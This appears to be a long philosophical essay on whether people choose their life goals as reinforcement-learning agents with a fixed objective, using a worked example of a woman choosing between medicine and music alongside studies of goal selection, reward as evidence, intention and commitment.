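Some findings about people fit the idea. In a gambling experiment that Gershman cites, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt from moment to moment. People also tend to prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even when the rising series pays less in total. If someone overrates her prospects, U is negative, so she should avoid learning the truth. Gershman suggests that this might help explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease tend both to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing.

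But enjoying a surprise is different from choosing a goal in order to be surprised. If Mara gave her life to music because she expected it to exceed her expectations, and lost interest once it stopped doing so, we might doubt that she had ever loved it. Gershman acknowledges that new experiments are needed to test whether people select goals this way.

### What people choose when nobody sets the goal

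In most experiments on learning, the experimenter tells people what to aim for. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) describes an online alchemy game in which 175 university students chose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, a student picked one of six potions and tried to make it by adding ingredients in the right order. The flask then either filled up or stayed empty. Students received no outside reward for a successful potion.

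Ordinary learning progress in such a game is zero until the first success. But a person trying to open a combination lock gets closer with every combination she rules out. Molinaro and colleagues call this *latent learning progress*. They tracked it by the share of possible sequences that a student had not yet tried, which dropped to zero once she found the right one. A four-ingredient potion had 24 possible sequences, so after 18 different wrong sequences, the share left was 25%.

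They then compared five models of how students picked potions and gave each an average weight for how well it accounted for the choices. A model that combined past performance with latent progress scored 0.63, and the same model with the relationships between recipes added scored 0.22. Performance with ordinary learning progress scored 0.12, and performance alone scored 0.00. On average, students favoured potions that they had not yet mastered but were close to working out. They also picked each four-ingredient potion in 19% of rounds and each two-ingredient potion in 15%, although they failed more often with four ingredients. A group of eight students instead mostly repeated a few potions they could already make.

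In an earlier study, Ten and colleagues (2021) had people choose repeatedly among four learning activities of different difficulty. Molinaro and colleagues report that both performance and ordinary learning progress influenced those choices, so latent learning progress may matter most when successes are rare and people can reason about what they have ruled out.

Children also choose goals that make a task harder. Gershman describes two experiments that Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz published in 2023, with children aged four and five. In one, some pencils on a wall were within easy reach and others required a jump. Most children who had to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while children told to play preferred the ones they had to jump for. In the other, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most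 of those told to play followed the spiral. The playing children were still efficient if their goal was to jump or to walk the spiral.

These studies are good evidence that people choose goals that nobody set for them and that bring no obvious benefit. However, the goals were small, and the students chose them from a menu, whereas people often invent their own.

The studies also give no evidence against a fixed objective. The most successful model of the potion game used one set of weights for each student throughout the game, and predicted her goals from how well she was doing and how close she was to a solution. The better such a model predicts people's goals, the more reason we have to think they select those goals by a standard that stays the same, at least for the length of a game.

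### Is the higher-order objective fixed too?

An agent uses a *higher-order objective* to select among lower-level reward functions or goals. Gershman's agent has one that never changes. Mara can switch from the reward function for music to the one for medicine, but she always selects whichever has the highest U. The contradiction then returns, because if she chose music because it served her higher-order objective, claim 4 implies that music is only a means to pleasant surprises.

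Gershman himself remarks that any two-level task can be rewritten as a single "flat" MDP with more information in its state. To do this for Mara, we include her current goal and estimates in the state. Her actions include adopting a goal as well as playing and studying, and her reward at each step is the prediction error. This rule never changes, so adopting a new goal changes Mara's state, as becoming thirsty would, but not her reward function.

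The objection does not depend on the rewriting, which proves little by itself because a fixed reward function can describe almost any behaviour if the state can include anything. Gershman's agent selects its goals by expected prediction error, so the fixed standard explains its choices rather than just describing them. The objection still holds though the standard is subjective. People with different estimates will assign different values of U to the same goal, but they all use the same formula, just as a thirsty person and a sated one can get different rewards from water under one rule.

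Perhaps Mara could also choose α, the weight that sets how much surprise matters to her. She would then need some basis for preferring one weight to another. That basis would be a third level, and the same question would arise there. De Font-Reaulx argues more generally against identifying reward with the achievement of acquired goals. Learning requires a target, and on that view the final goal is the target, so learning can't explain how a person came to have it.

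Molinaro and Collins accept that their theory is circular, because goals determine what people find rewarding and rewards determine which goals they select. They think the circularity may be real and may explain how interests develop. A child who happens to start playing the piano finds music rewarding, notices it more, and is more likely to choose a musical goal next time. There might then be no fixed objective, only a fixed way in which goals and rewards change each other.

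This would answer de Font-Reaulx, since not every lasting change in a person is learning towards a target. People also pick up goals from those around them. But a person could go through such changes without choosing any of them. Molinaro and Collins use the same circle to explain compulsive drug-seeking, in which drugs boost reward, making people more likely to select the goal of getting drugs. If Mara came to music in a similar way, claim 3 could be false without her having chosen what to live for.

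The regress could also end in something arbitrary. Juechems and Summerfield say they do not know how people compute their goals, but they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary and otherwise tied to a person's identity. A goal adopted for no reason serves no objective, but Mara does not seem to pick hers at random. If her identity determined the goal, we can ask where that identity came from.

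Gershman replies that the two levels still work differently. Once an agent has chosen a goal, it can plan in a much smaller space. If Mara has 1,000 possible situations and 20 possible goals, the flat task has 20,000 combinations, and many more when it includes her estimates. With music as her goal, she only has to plan for 1,000 situations. The disadvantage is that she may keep pursuing a bad goal, but people do that too. Gershman also contrasts his model with options, which all serve a single reward function.

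Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, suggest a deeper difference, arguing that an agent's goal determines which of its experiences it treats as the same. If you only want to reach the park, every route there is equivalent, but if you also want coffee, the routes that pass your favourite café form a separate group. Mara would therefore divide up her life differently as a musician and as a doctor, and she might have no neutral list of situations from which to construct the flat task. An observer might still construct it for her, however. The theory also starts from a goal, so it does not explain how she came to have one.

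The reply does show how Mara can pursue music for its own sake when she practises. Her lower-level reward function gives her a reward of 1 for reaching her musical goal, whether or not she is surprised. Her higher-order objective matters when she selects a goal, but she need not aim at it afterwards. The agent's design builds in Schmidtz's distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it. The reply works by rejecting claim 4, however. Claim 3 remains true of her higher-order objective, which she did not select.

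### Choices that change the chooser

All of these models need a way to compare goals before selecting one. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make this comparison for some of life's most important choices. Someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about.

Suppose that entering either career would immediately change Mara's reward function. As a doctor, she would get 12 from a year of medicine after training and 2 from a year of music. As a musician, she would get 3 from a year of medicine after training and 14 from a year of music. Medicine still takes two unrewarding years of training, and the discount factor is still 0.9.

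| Reward function used to score both careers | Value of medicine | Value of music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one she has now | 81 | 70 |
| The one she would have as a doctor | 97.2 | 20 |
| The one she would have as a musician | 24.3 | 140 |

Whichever career she enters, she will be glad of it and think the other would have been much worse.

She could compare the rewards she would actually receive, which come to 97.2 in medicine and 140 in music. But she would then still have a fixed higher-order objective, which is to maximise reward by whatever function she has at the time. That objective is also unattractive, because pursuing it would mean taking a pill that made her find a year of staring at a wall worth 1,000, which is the kind of cheating Gershman wants to exclude.

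Paul suggests that people can make such choices for the sake of revelation, which means finding out what the new life is like and who they will become in it. This resembles the attraction to surprise, except that Gershman's agent must have some reason to expect the surprise to be pleasant. But if Mara chooses music to find out who she would become, she acts on a wish she already has. Paul gives good reason to doubt claim 2, because Mara may have no reliable expectations about how well either life would serve her objective. But Paul does not show that Mara selects her new reward function, because Mara selects an experience that then changes her.

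In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people usually acquire new values through years of work rather than through one decision. She distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person tries to satisfy values she already has. Someone who takes a class to learn to love classical music suspects that it deserves to be loved but knows she does not yet see why. Callard calls such a person's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she does not fully have yet. Callard's account fits Sheldon's finding that people can adopt a goal without caring about it, because the account treats coming to care as a further task.

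The regress seems to show that Mara's new values must either follow from her old ones, so that nothing in her has fundamentally changed, or not follow from them, so that the change is arbitrary. Callard replies that an aspirant takes her standard from the values of the later self she is trying to become. At fifteen, Mara distrusts her own taste and tries to hear what a better musician would hear, rather than judging music by how well it serves what she currently wants.

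But Mara has more than one possible later self. The doctor and the musician in the table would each approve of the life that produced her, so Mara cannot use their approval to choose between them. If she favours the musician only because she already admires musicians, she is using her present values to choose her future ones. Callard can reply that the aspirant is responding to something in music that is worth loving, which she sees dimly at first and more clearly as she practises. Mara could then be right or wrong about music, but she would be gradually learning the standard that makes music worth loving rather than creating it. That standard may have been the same before she began to play.

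## Treating the choice of a goal as a discovery about a fixed target

If music was worth loving before Mara could hear why, she may have had the same objective all along and only gradually found out what satisfies it. An agent can have one objective its whole life without knowing much about it, so someone who holds this view can keep claim 3, that people are learning agents with a fixed objective, and still explain why Mara feels she has come to care about something new.

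### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx defends a view of this kind, which he calls *evidentialism about reward*. He starts from the expectation that reward in humans should be simple enough for the brain to produce innately and should also be what a person is ultimately trying to get. The signals that food, sex and pain set off are simple, but if people aimed at them, the best life would consist of pressing a button that set them off directly. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are a more plausible target, but they are far from simple, and an account based on them faces the regress about where the goals came from.

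He solves this by separating the two roles. The simple, innate signals drive learning, but they are only evidence about the target, which he calls *basic value*. He compares this to vision. Light falling on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, an enjoyable day on a hospital ward changes Mara's estimate of what medicine is worth, which is not an estimate of how much enjoyment she will get.

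This explains why a sensible person might refuse to press the button. Pressing it would produce misleading evidence, which she can discount once she knows its source, as she would an optical illusion. It also explains how thinking can change what someone wants without any new reward. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

The blog post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* presents a very similar idea through the example of a man who enjoys a dish called escamoles, then feels disgusted on learning that it is made of ant larvae. He realises that he would feel disgust at eating any insect, whatever he valued. The disgust is therefore weak evidence against the dish, and he partly restores his original opinion.

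Philosophers have long compared desire itself to perception. McCormack (2023) defends a version in which a desire represents an action as good in some respect, and tries to explain why some desires persist despite contrary evidence. De Font-Reaulx applies the comparison to the signals from which people learn what to want. His theory is fairly new, and de Font-Reaulx (2025) lists a related paper, *What Stands to Desire as Perception Stands to Belief?*, as work in progress.

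### A target the agent cannot observe

In the model, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value of every step the agent might take. The agent never observes θ. After each step, it receives an observation whose probability depends on θ, and it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new probability of θ = old probability of θ × probability of the observation given θ / overall probability of the observation

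The agent then values an option by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. A standard MDP is the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same number, so the agent has nothing to infer.

Suppose Mara considers two hypotheses, that basic value favours healing and that it favours making music. The career it favours is worth 81 to her, and the other is worth 40. She starts with a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis, so each career has an expected value of 0.5 × 81 + 0.5 × 40 = 60.5.

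She then spends two weeks on a hospital ward. A good week has a probability of 0.8 if basic value favours healing and 0.4 if it favours music. Assuming that the first week does not affect the second, two good weeks have a probability of 0.64 if basic value favours healing and 0.16 if it favours music. After two good weeks, the probability that basic value favours healing rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8.

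| What happens on the ward | Probability that basic value favours healing | Expected value of medicine | Expected value of music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Two good weeks | 0.8 | 72.8 | 48.2 |
| One good week and one bad | 0.4 | 56.4 | 64.6 |
| Two bad weeks | 0.1 | 44.1 | 76.9 |

After two good weeks, Mara may well say that she has started to care about medicine. In the model, only her beliefs about θ have changed.

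Under the model, she also has a reason not to choose too soon. Before she goes to the ward, the probability is 0.4 that both weeks will be good, 0.4 that they will be mixed and 0.2 that both will be bad. If she picks the career that looks better after the two weeks, she can expect a value of 0.4 × 72.8 + 0.4 × 64.6 + 0.2 × 76.9, or about 70.3. If she picked either career now, she could expect only 60.5. She should therefore be willing to give up nearly 10 units of value for the two weeks, and she should avoid commitments that she could not undo.

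Probably no one does these sums when choosing a career, but de Font-Reaulx points out that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also work. The agent treats each signal as if it were the reward. If the signal equals basic value on average, then in simple tasks where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, its estimates still converge on the true values. Suppose a year of medicine has a basic value of 10 and gives Mara signals of 14, 7, 9 and 10 in four successive years. The first three are wrong, but their errors cancel out.

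Errors in the signal do not cancel out if they all point the same way. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone whose basic value favours healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. If a salad has a basic value of 5 and a signal of 2, while a doughnut has a basic value of 1 and a signal of 8, simple learning will lead her to choose doughnuts, however many salads she eats.

### Neither ends nor means

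According to claim 4, what someone chooses because it serves a fixed objective is only a means to that objective. De Font-Reaulx rejects the division between means and ends that this claim depends on. He holds that nothing is valuable simply as an end or simply as a means, because every motivation aims to track expected basic value.

The comparison with distance shows why this might undercut claim 4. Someone who judges that a tree is ten metres away treats the distance as a feature of the tree, not as something the tree is a means to. Similarly, if Mara judges that playing music has great basic value, she need not be using music to produce something else. But a reward signal is a separate event that music causes, so an agent that aimed at the signal would be using music as a means.

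De Font-Reaulx probably goes too far in saying that nothing is simply an end or a means. His own model separates the basic value of a step from the value function, which also includes the value of everything that follows. Grinding coffee beans has a high expected value but almost no basic value. So we can still ask how much of music's value to Mara comes from playing it and how much from what playing leads to. Claim 1 requires this distinction because it is about pursuing something for its own sake.

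Evidentialism also does not remove the worry that Mara would exchange music for anything better, because it explains how music can be more than a means but not how it could be irreplaceable.

### Learning what matters from experience

Elijah Millgram had defended a related view of reasoning since the 1990s. His *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993) describes Michelle, who looked after office plants. She revived a nearly dead tree because replacing it would have been expensive, and was surprised to find the work thrilling. She concluded that she liked bringing living things back to health and wanted her next job to involve it, which was a new end for her.

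Millgram thinks Michelle's pleasure was a judgment that tending trees was desirable, and that it could have been mistaken. It was like the conviction someone feels when she looks in the fridge and sees milk. Her conviction guides what she believes, but she looked to find out about the milk, not to feel convinced. Millgram therefore thinks that anyone who says Michelle always wanted pleasure and simply found a new source of it misunderstands what pleasure does.

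He adds that aiming at pleasure would be like seeking out well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men with briefcases because they are so convincing. Once you knew why you were seeking them out, they would stop convincing you. Similarly, if you knew that your pleasures were unrelated to anything desirable, they would come to seem hollow and soon stop being pleasures.

Displeasure can be evidence too. Pat, a dancer who supported herself as a waitress, kept starting jobs enthusiastically, coming to hate them and getting fired. She eventually took her despair as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing and quit on the first day of a new job. She later worked for an architect and danced in the evenings. Millgram stresses that she gave up waitressing because something was wrong with it for her, not to feel better.

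Millgram calls this way of learning *practical induction*. People can learn this way without committing years to a mistake, because they can test parts of a large goal first, as he explains in the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*. Mara could find out how she feels about night shifts, memorising anatomy and talking to frightened patients before she applies to medical school.

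But Millgram does not think all this learning is about a single target. He denies that rational choice requires maximising one quantity, and he says in the interview that no one thing makes everything worthwhile. He also argues that people could not be born with the goals they need, because they keep moving into specialised ways of life that evolution could not have prepared them for. A migrating bird can manage with a built-in desire to fly south, but a chemist who becomes a factory manager has to learn what matters in the new job.

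De Font-Reaulx could accept nearly all of this and say that Michelle learned how much basic value there is in tending trees. But Millgram gives a reason to distrust such redescriptions. Suppose I want a blender, think it over and decide on a food processor instead. Someone who thinks all reasoning is about means can say that I really wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. If I then decide on expensive spices, they can say that I really wanted excitement in the kitchen. The supposed desire becomes more general each time I change my mind, and the desire for basic value may just be the most general one available.

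### Is basic value an invented quantity?

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a single quantity that controls how motivated a person is. He asks us to imagine Kurt, who optimises for holiness. Kurt's attempts to find holiness can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx therefore argues that evidentialism does not require values to exist outside people's minds.

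This answers the charge that the theory relies on mysterious facts about value, but it makes it harder to call the choice of a goal a discovery. If nothing is holy, no pilgrimage brings Kurt's estimate of holiness closer to the truth. For De Font-Reaulx, whether anything makes people's estimates of value accurate is a separate question. But his convergence results concern estimates that approach the values determined by the true θ. Without a true θ, Mara would not be discovering anything when she changed her mind about medicine.

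A similar model for robots does not have this problem. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats what a human does as evidence about the human's reward function, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives this rule for a robot's beliefs:

P(r given the choice) ∝ P(r) × e^(β × reward of the choice under r) / sum of e^(β × reward under r) over all options

Here r is a possible reward function, and β measures how reliably the human picks the better option. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that Mara gets a reward of 1 from medicine and 0 from music, or the reverse. If she picks medicine, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 if β is 1, and to more than 0.99 if β is 5. The robot's estimate can be right or wrong because the reward function is supposed to be in Mara. It is less clear where the target is when Mara learns about her own.

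The fixed target may be a pattern in a person's reward signals. According to the blog post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly summarizes those signals. Harry Potter does not exist, but readers can still learn about him and be wrong about him, because the books describe him consistently. The post acknowledges that people's signals may have no such summary, in which case they have no values to learn about.

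This would give Mara something to discover, but if her values are whatever best summarises her signals, the signals can mislead her occasionally but not most of the time. The post compares a drug rush to a television screen that suddenly turns half blue, which a viewer would blame on a fault in the set. But if most of a person's signals came from a drug, the best summary of them would include the drug. We could say that nearly all of Mara's pleasures had misled her only if her values were independent of the signals.

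The post also counts ageing and pregnancy as changes in a person's values, because they change her signals over a long period. De Font-Reaulx holds that the target never changes. He could say that basic value always depended on whether someone was pregnant. But if he can treat every such change this way, his theory will fit any life.

It is also unclear whether people have a single target. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that people learn values through several systems, which might have different reward functions. People may also have no reward function. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a long debate over whether people explicitly represent the values of actions, but argues that the main alternative models also involve value.

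The theory predicts that people will want something less when they learn that their pleasure in it had an irrelevant cause, even if the pleasure is as strong as before. Researchers could test this by secretly making a task more pleasant and then telling only some of the participants what they had done. The same gap between pleasure and wanting appears in a case from the online discussion *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, in which a sadist feels good when he hurts people but avoids it because he does not want to hurt them. But this sadist is imaginary, and a reward-seeker who expected to feel guilty might behave the same way.

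### When the evidence misleads

Even if Mara has a true target, her experience may mislead her about it, making her more certain without making her any more likely to be right. Suppose the staff on the ward are unusually kind, so that a week there has a 0.8 probability of being good whatever basic value favours. Mara doesn't know this and thinks a good week is twice as likely if basic value favours healing. After eight good weeks and two bad ones, she will be about 97% sure that basic value favours healing, although the ten weeks were no evidence for it.

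If she learns why the weeks were good, she can correct the mistake. A good week then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule her probability returns to 0.5. Simple temporal-difference learning cannot make this correction because it cannot represent where a signal came from. The correction requires knowing which pleasures have irrelevant causes, and some causes are hard to identify. If Mara's parents praised her piano playing from the age of four, she may never know how much of her pleasure in music is evidence about music.

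She may also be considering the wrong hypotheses. If basic value favours teaching, both of her hypotheses are false, but the probabilities she assigns to them will still add up to 1. Until she thinks of a third career, evidence can only shift probability from one false hypothesis to the other.

Millgram would reply that sight is fallible too, but nobody concludes that we should stop using our eyes. He also notes that we can never compare a belief directly with the world, only with our other beliefs. This is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty. But Mara can check her eyes by walking up to the tree or measuring the distance with a tape, whereas she can check her pleasure in medicine mostly against more of her own pleasures and disappointments, which may share the same error.

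### Finding out and deciding

Under evidentialism, as under the view that chosen goals are subgoals, Mara can be right that both careers are open, that the choice is hers and that she can revise it. Evidentialism also preserves some of her feeling that nothing already in her settles the choice, since θ determines which career is better for her but not which she will choose. Before the two weeks on the ward, as far as she can tell, there is only a 40% chance that she will choose medicine.

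But the account leaves out her sense that she is deciding what to care about. She can decide to train as a doctor when she is 80% sure that basic value favours healing, and this is a real decision, since the evidence doesn't determine what she does. But her decision doesn't make medicine any more valuable. If basic value favours music, she has made a mistake, however committed she is to medicine. The inventor of a game, by contrast, can't be mistaken about its rules, because her decision makes them the rules.

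Jean-Paul Sartre thought our deepest choices were more like inventing than finding out. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he described a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student, whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, wanted to go to England and join the Free French. But his mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. He would certainly help her by staying, but if he left, he might help his whole country, or he might get stuck in a camp in Spain and help nobody. Sartre told him he was free and had to choose, which meant inventing an answer.

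Sartre also explained why the student could not simply consult his feelings. The student thought he should stay if he loved his mother enough, but Sartre held that only staying could show how strong that love was. This directly challenges evidentialism, because it implies that the evidence comes only after the choice and partly as a result of it.

Mara's two weeks on the ward suggest that this isn't always so. People can often try out part of a life before committing to it, and what they feel then is evidence, even if weak. But they can learn less in advance about choices that are more final. The student, for example, could not spend two weeks finding out what it would be like to have abandoned his mother.

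Charles Taylor argued in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that the student's case counts against Sartre. The choice is agonising because the student's mother and his country both already have a claim on him. If he had created these claims by choosing them, he could end his dilemma by cancelling one, or create an equally terrible dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream. Taylor concluded that a radical choice, one that rests on no prior evaluation, is unintelligible. If the student is weighing things that already matter to him, his choice is not radical, and if he just throws himself one way, it is hard to see what he has chosen.

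Taylor's argument makes it very plausible that Mara must already care about something before she can choose what to live for. But it does not show that a fixed quantity ranks the things she cares about. Taylor thought that people can be wrong when they put into words what matters to them, but that their words also partly shape what matters to them. If Mara comes to describe her music as a way of keeping faith with her grandmother, she may be noticing something already true and also making it more important to her. She would then be partly discovering her target and partly changing it, which the evidentialist model does not allow.

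Millgram argued that it is impossible in principle to simply decide to want something, because a desire is supposed to reflect whether its object is desirable. If Mara took a pill that made her drawn to medicine, he would say she had no reason to act on the attraction. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, replies that if the pill gave her a genuine desire, the desire itself would be a reason. He suggests that deciding to desire something is just another kind of action, and that reason limits which desires we take up in the same way it limits what we do.

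Shemmer holds that a rational decision to take up a desire depends on a person's existing motivations just as much as a decision to act does. So even if he is right, Mara would decide to want medicine because of motivations she already had, and a defender of the fixed-objective model could say that these included her objective.

Evidentialism is least useful when there is no more evidence to gather. If Mara had learned everything there was to learn and still valued both careers at 60.5, she would have to choose between them without further evidence to guide her.

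## Committing to a goal that the objective does not single out

Suppose that music gives Mara 8.1 a year and that she has nothing left to learn about either music or medicine. Music is then worth 8.1 × 10 = 81, the same as medicine. According to claim 2, a learning agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its objective best, but here two careers tie for best. Her objective rules out anything worth less than 81, but something else has to explain which of the two she enters.

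Suppose she picks medicine. Her reward function and discount factor stay the same, but the comparison between the careers changes as she trains. It would not have changed if she had picked music.

| Years since her choice | If she picked medicine | If she picked music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Medicine 81, music 81 | Medicine 81, music 81 |
| 1 | Medicine 90, music 81 | Medicine 81, music 81 |
| 2 | Medicine 100, music 81 | Medicine 81, music 81 |

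As before, medicine is worth more the closer she is to qualifying. After two years she has a good reason to stay in medicine, but only because she picked it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this the snowball effect in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

Mara's two years give her a reason to continue because they have brought a doctor's life closer. If her degree were going to become worthless on the day she finished, she would have spent the same two years but have no reason to go on. Continuing just because one has already put a lot in would be a mistake, though people do seem to make it. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), people chose repeatedly between goals that paid only once they had reached a set target. They gave too much weight to the progress they had already made, compared with their chances of success.

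If Mara picks music, it stays tied with medicine under her objective, so she could leave for medicine in any year without losing anything. If she tossed a coin every year to decide, she would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing music ten times in a row, and once she had spent a year in medicine she would have a reason to stay there. By the standard of her objective, deciding by coin toss would be just as good as a lifetime of playing. If she is to spend her life in music, something besides the objective has to keep her there.

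### Intentions and plans

Bratman's theory suggests that an *intention*, a settled commitment to a course of action, could do this. Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go.

*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) draws two differences between intentions and desires from the philosophical literature. Mara can want to be both a full-time doctor and a full-time musician, but she can't sensibly intend to be both if she knows it is impossible. An intention also has to be fulfilled in the right way. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, Tom sets out to buy poison to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The death satisfies Tom's desire without fulfilling his intention.

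Intentions also differ from beliefs about the future. Mara may believe that she will fail her anatomy exam without intending to fail it. She may intend to post a letter on her way home while suspecting that she will forget.

Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Once Mara intends to start medical school in September, she has to find somewhere to live and a way to pay the fees. If an orchestra invites her on a tour that autumn, she can decline without working out what it would be worth, because she can't do both. She can leave other questions open for years, such as whether to become a surgeon.

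People need such filters because they have limited time to think. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched a design for an artificial agent in which a major role of plans is to limit further reasoning. The filter would save little time if the agent kept questioning its plans, so an intention also has to resist reconsideration. According to Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, philosophers hold that it takes more contrary evidence to reopen an intention than it took to form it. A musician with a stable intention doesn't reconsider her choice every year, so she doesn't toss a coin every year.

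But sometimes she will ask it. Suppose that after five years a friend persuades her to reconsider, and she finds that both careers are still worth 81. "I decided on music five years ago" now seems a strange reason to stay, just as "I used to think so" is a strange reason to keep a belief you are re-examining.

Bratman addresses a similar problem in *Rational Planning Agency*, where he grants that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why someone should stick to her plans in a particular case. He adds that consistent and stable plans are connected with governing oneself, both at a single time and over the years. If Mara changed direction whenever someone raised the question, she might lose no reward, but she would do less to shape her own life. Altner suggests that a person's earlier self might sometimes have rational authority over their present self.

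A defender of claim 2 could say that if Mara cares about governing her own life, her reward function must already include a reward for doing so. Staying in music would then be worth more than 81, and her intention would have no tie to settle. If her reward function includes no such reward, her reason for staying has nothing to do with her objective. Bratman's theory conflicts with claim 2 only in this second case.

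### Ties, near-ties and options that have no ranking

The standard model allows exact ties. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest expected value, so if two actions share that value, there is more than one optimal policy.

In a near-tie, one option is better, but finding out which would lose more value than it gained. Suppose Mara knows that one career is worth 82 and the other 80, but not which is which. If she picks one now, she can expect 81. If she spends an unrewarding year finding out, she can expect only 0.9 × 82 = 73.8. At the same discount rate, she should spend at most about six weeks finding out. If it would take longer, she does best to pick either career now, even though she has a 50% chance of picking the worse one.

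The third kind of gap is *incommensurability*, in which neither option is better but they are not equally good either. Joseph Raz, who gave a well-known account of it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), offered a test. Suppose Mara can't say that either career is better, and then an orchestra offers her slightly better pay. The new offer is better than the old one, so if music and medicine had been equally good, it would also be better than medicine. If it isn't better than medicine, the two careers were not equally good.

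A single-number objective rules this out because of the completeness condition. If both careers are worth 81 and the new offer adds 0.1 a year to music, then music is worth 82 and Mara should choose it.

Uncertainty alone would not explain why Mara still has no preference after the new offer. If her estimates might be wrong by 20, an improvement of 1 will hardly feel decisive, but it still breaks a tie between expected values. An agent that maximises expected return should take a certain improvement of 1, however unsure it is about everything else. If Mara still has no preference, she is either ignoring small differences or not ranking the careers by a single number.

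Her fixed standard might consist of more than one number. Suppose she scores each life for achievement and for companionship, and ranks one life above another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Medicine scores 81 for achievement and 60 for companionship, and music scores 70 and 75. Neither career ranks above the other, and raising music's achievement score to 71 does not change this. She could use this standard all her life, so her objective would be fixed in a looser sense, but she would not be maximising a discounted sum of rewards.

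The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in many hard choices the options are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options *on a par*. In her view, when the reasons for each option do not settle the choice, a person can commit to one, and the commitment creates a new reason to pursue it. Mara could then make it true that she has most reason to be a musician by committing to it. This fits Mara's sense that she is deciding what to care about much better than evidentialism does.

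Chang thinks a commitment can create reasons only when the other reasons do not settle the choice, so Mara could not make a year of staring at a wall worthwhile by committing to it.

A fixed reward function could produce similar behaviour. Suppose it adds 1 for every year Mara spends in a career she has committed to. An extra 1 a year is worth 10 in total, so each career would be worth 91 if she committed to it. The careers would stay tied until she committed to music. Medicine would then be worth only 81, unless she could move her commitment to it. But Chang holds that Mara's will gives her the new reason to choose music, whereas here the reason would come from a reward function she did not choose.

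### Evidence that people stick to goals

If people care only about expected reward, having picked a goal should not matter to them when another is as good or better. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a computer game. Fifty students tried to steer a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. They knew that the figure had a 10% chance of drifting off course on each step.

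The last drift was planned rather than random. As soon as a student's move showed which restaurant she was heading for, the program pushed the figure the other way, so that the other restaurant was now closer. Of the 50 students, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. A model that maximised expected reward never did so in 50 runs. In a second experiment, the last drift left the figure equally far from both restaurants, and 19 of 20 people kept to their first goal, compared with 11 of 20 runs of the model.

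People also gave up options they could have kept without taking a longer path. Some maps had a fork where one path led to a single restaurant and another, equally short, kept both restaurants within reach. When people reached the fork after four steps, they took the path to a single restaurant an estimated 86% of the time. In an online version with new participants, they did so 64% of the time after four steps but 34% of the time when the fork came at the start. People seem to keep both options open until they have had time to settle on a goal, and then prefer to give one up.

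Perhaps they were avoiding the effort of planning a new route. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because some maps were so simple that replanning would have taken almost no effort. They suggest that people may also act in ways that make their intentions easy to read, even when nobody is watching.

Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, made the comparison even simpler. They asked adults to choose between problems, such as helping a family of hungry kittens and helping a family of lost ones. Each problem came with a task, and one task always took more work, such as 20 clicks instead of 5. People who saw the tasks before choosing took the harder one an estimated 18% of the time. Others chose a problem before learning that it came with the harder task, and they kept to it an estimated 86% of the time, although they could switch.

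These people had not yet done any work, so they were not persisting because of effort already spent. They were also not just avoiding a change of mind, because in a second experiment people kept to the harder task an estimated 78% of the time, but only 39% of the time if they learned that their chosen problem no longer needed solving. Chu and Schulz propose that a goal becomes rewarding as soon as someone adopts it, because it gives them something definite to think about and do. They found the same pattern in children aged four to six.

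If goals are rewarding in this way, the results do not show that people depart from maximizing reward. The model in the restaurant game received no reward for keeping to its first goal, and a model with a small bonus for doing so might behave much as the students did. The experiments are therefore evidence against the simple reward function used in the model, but not against every fixed reward function. They also show that picking a goal can change what someone does next, even if she has no other reason to prefer that goal.

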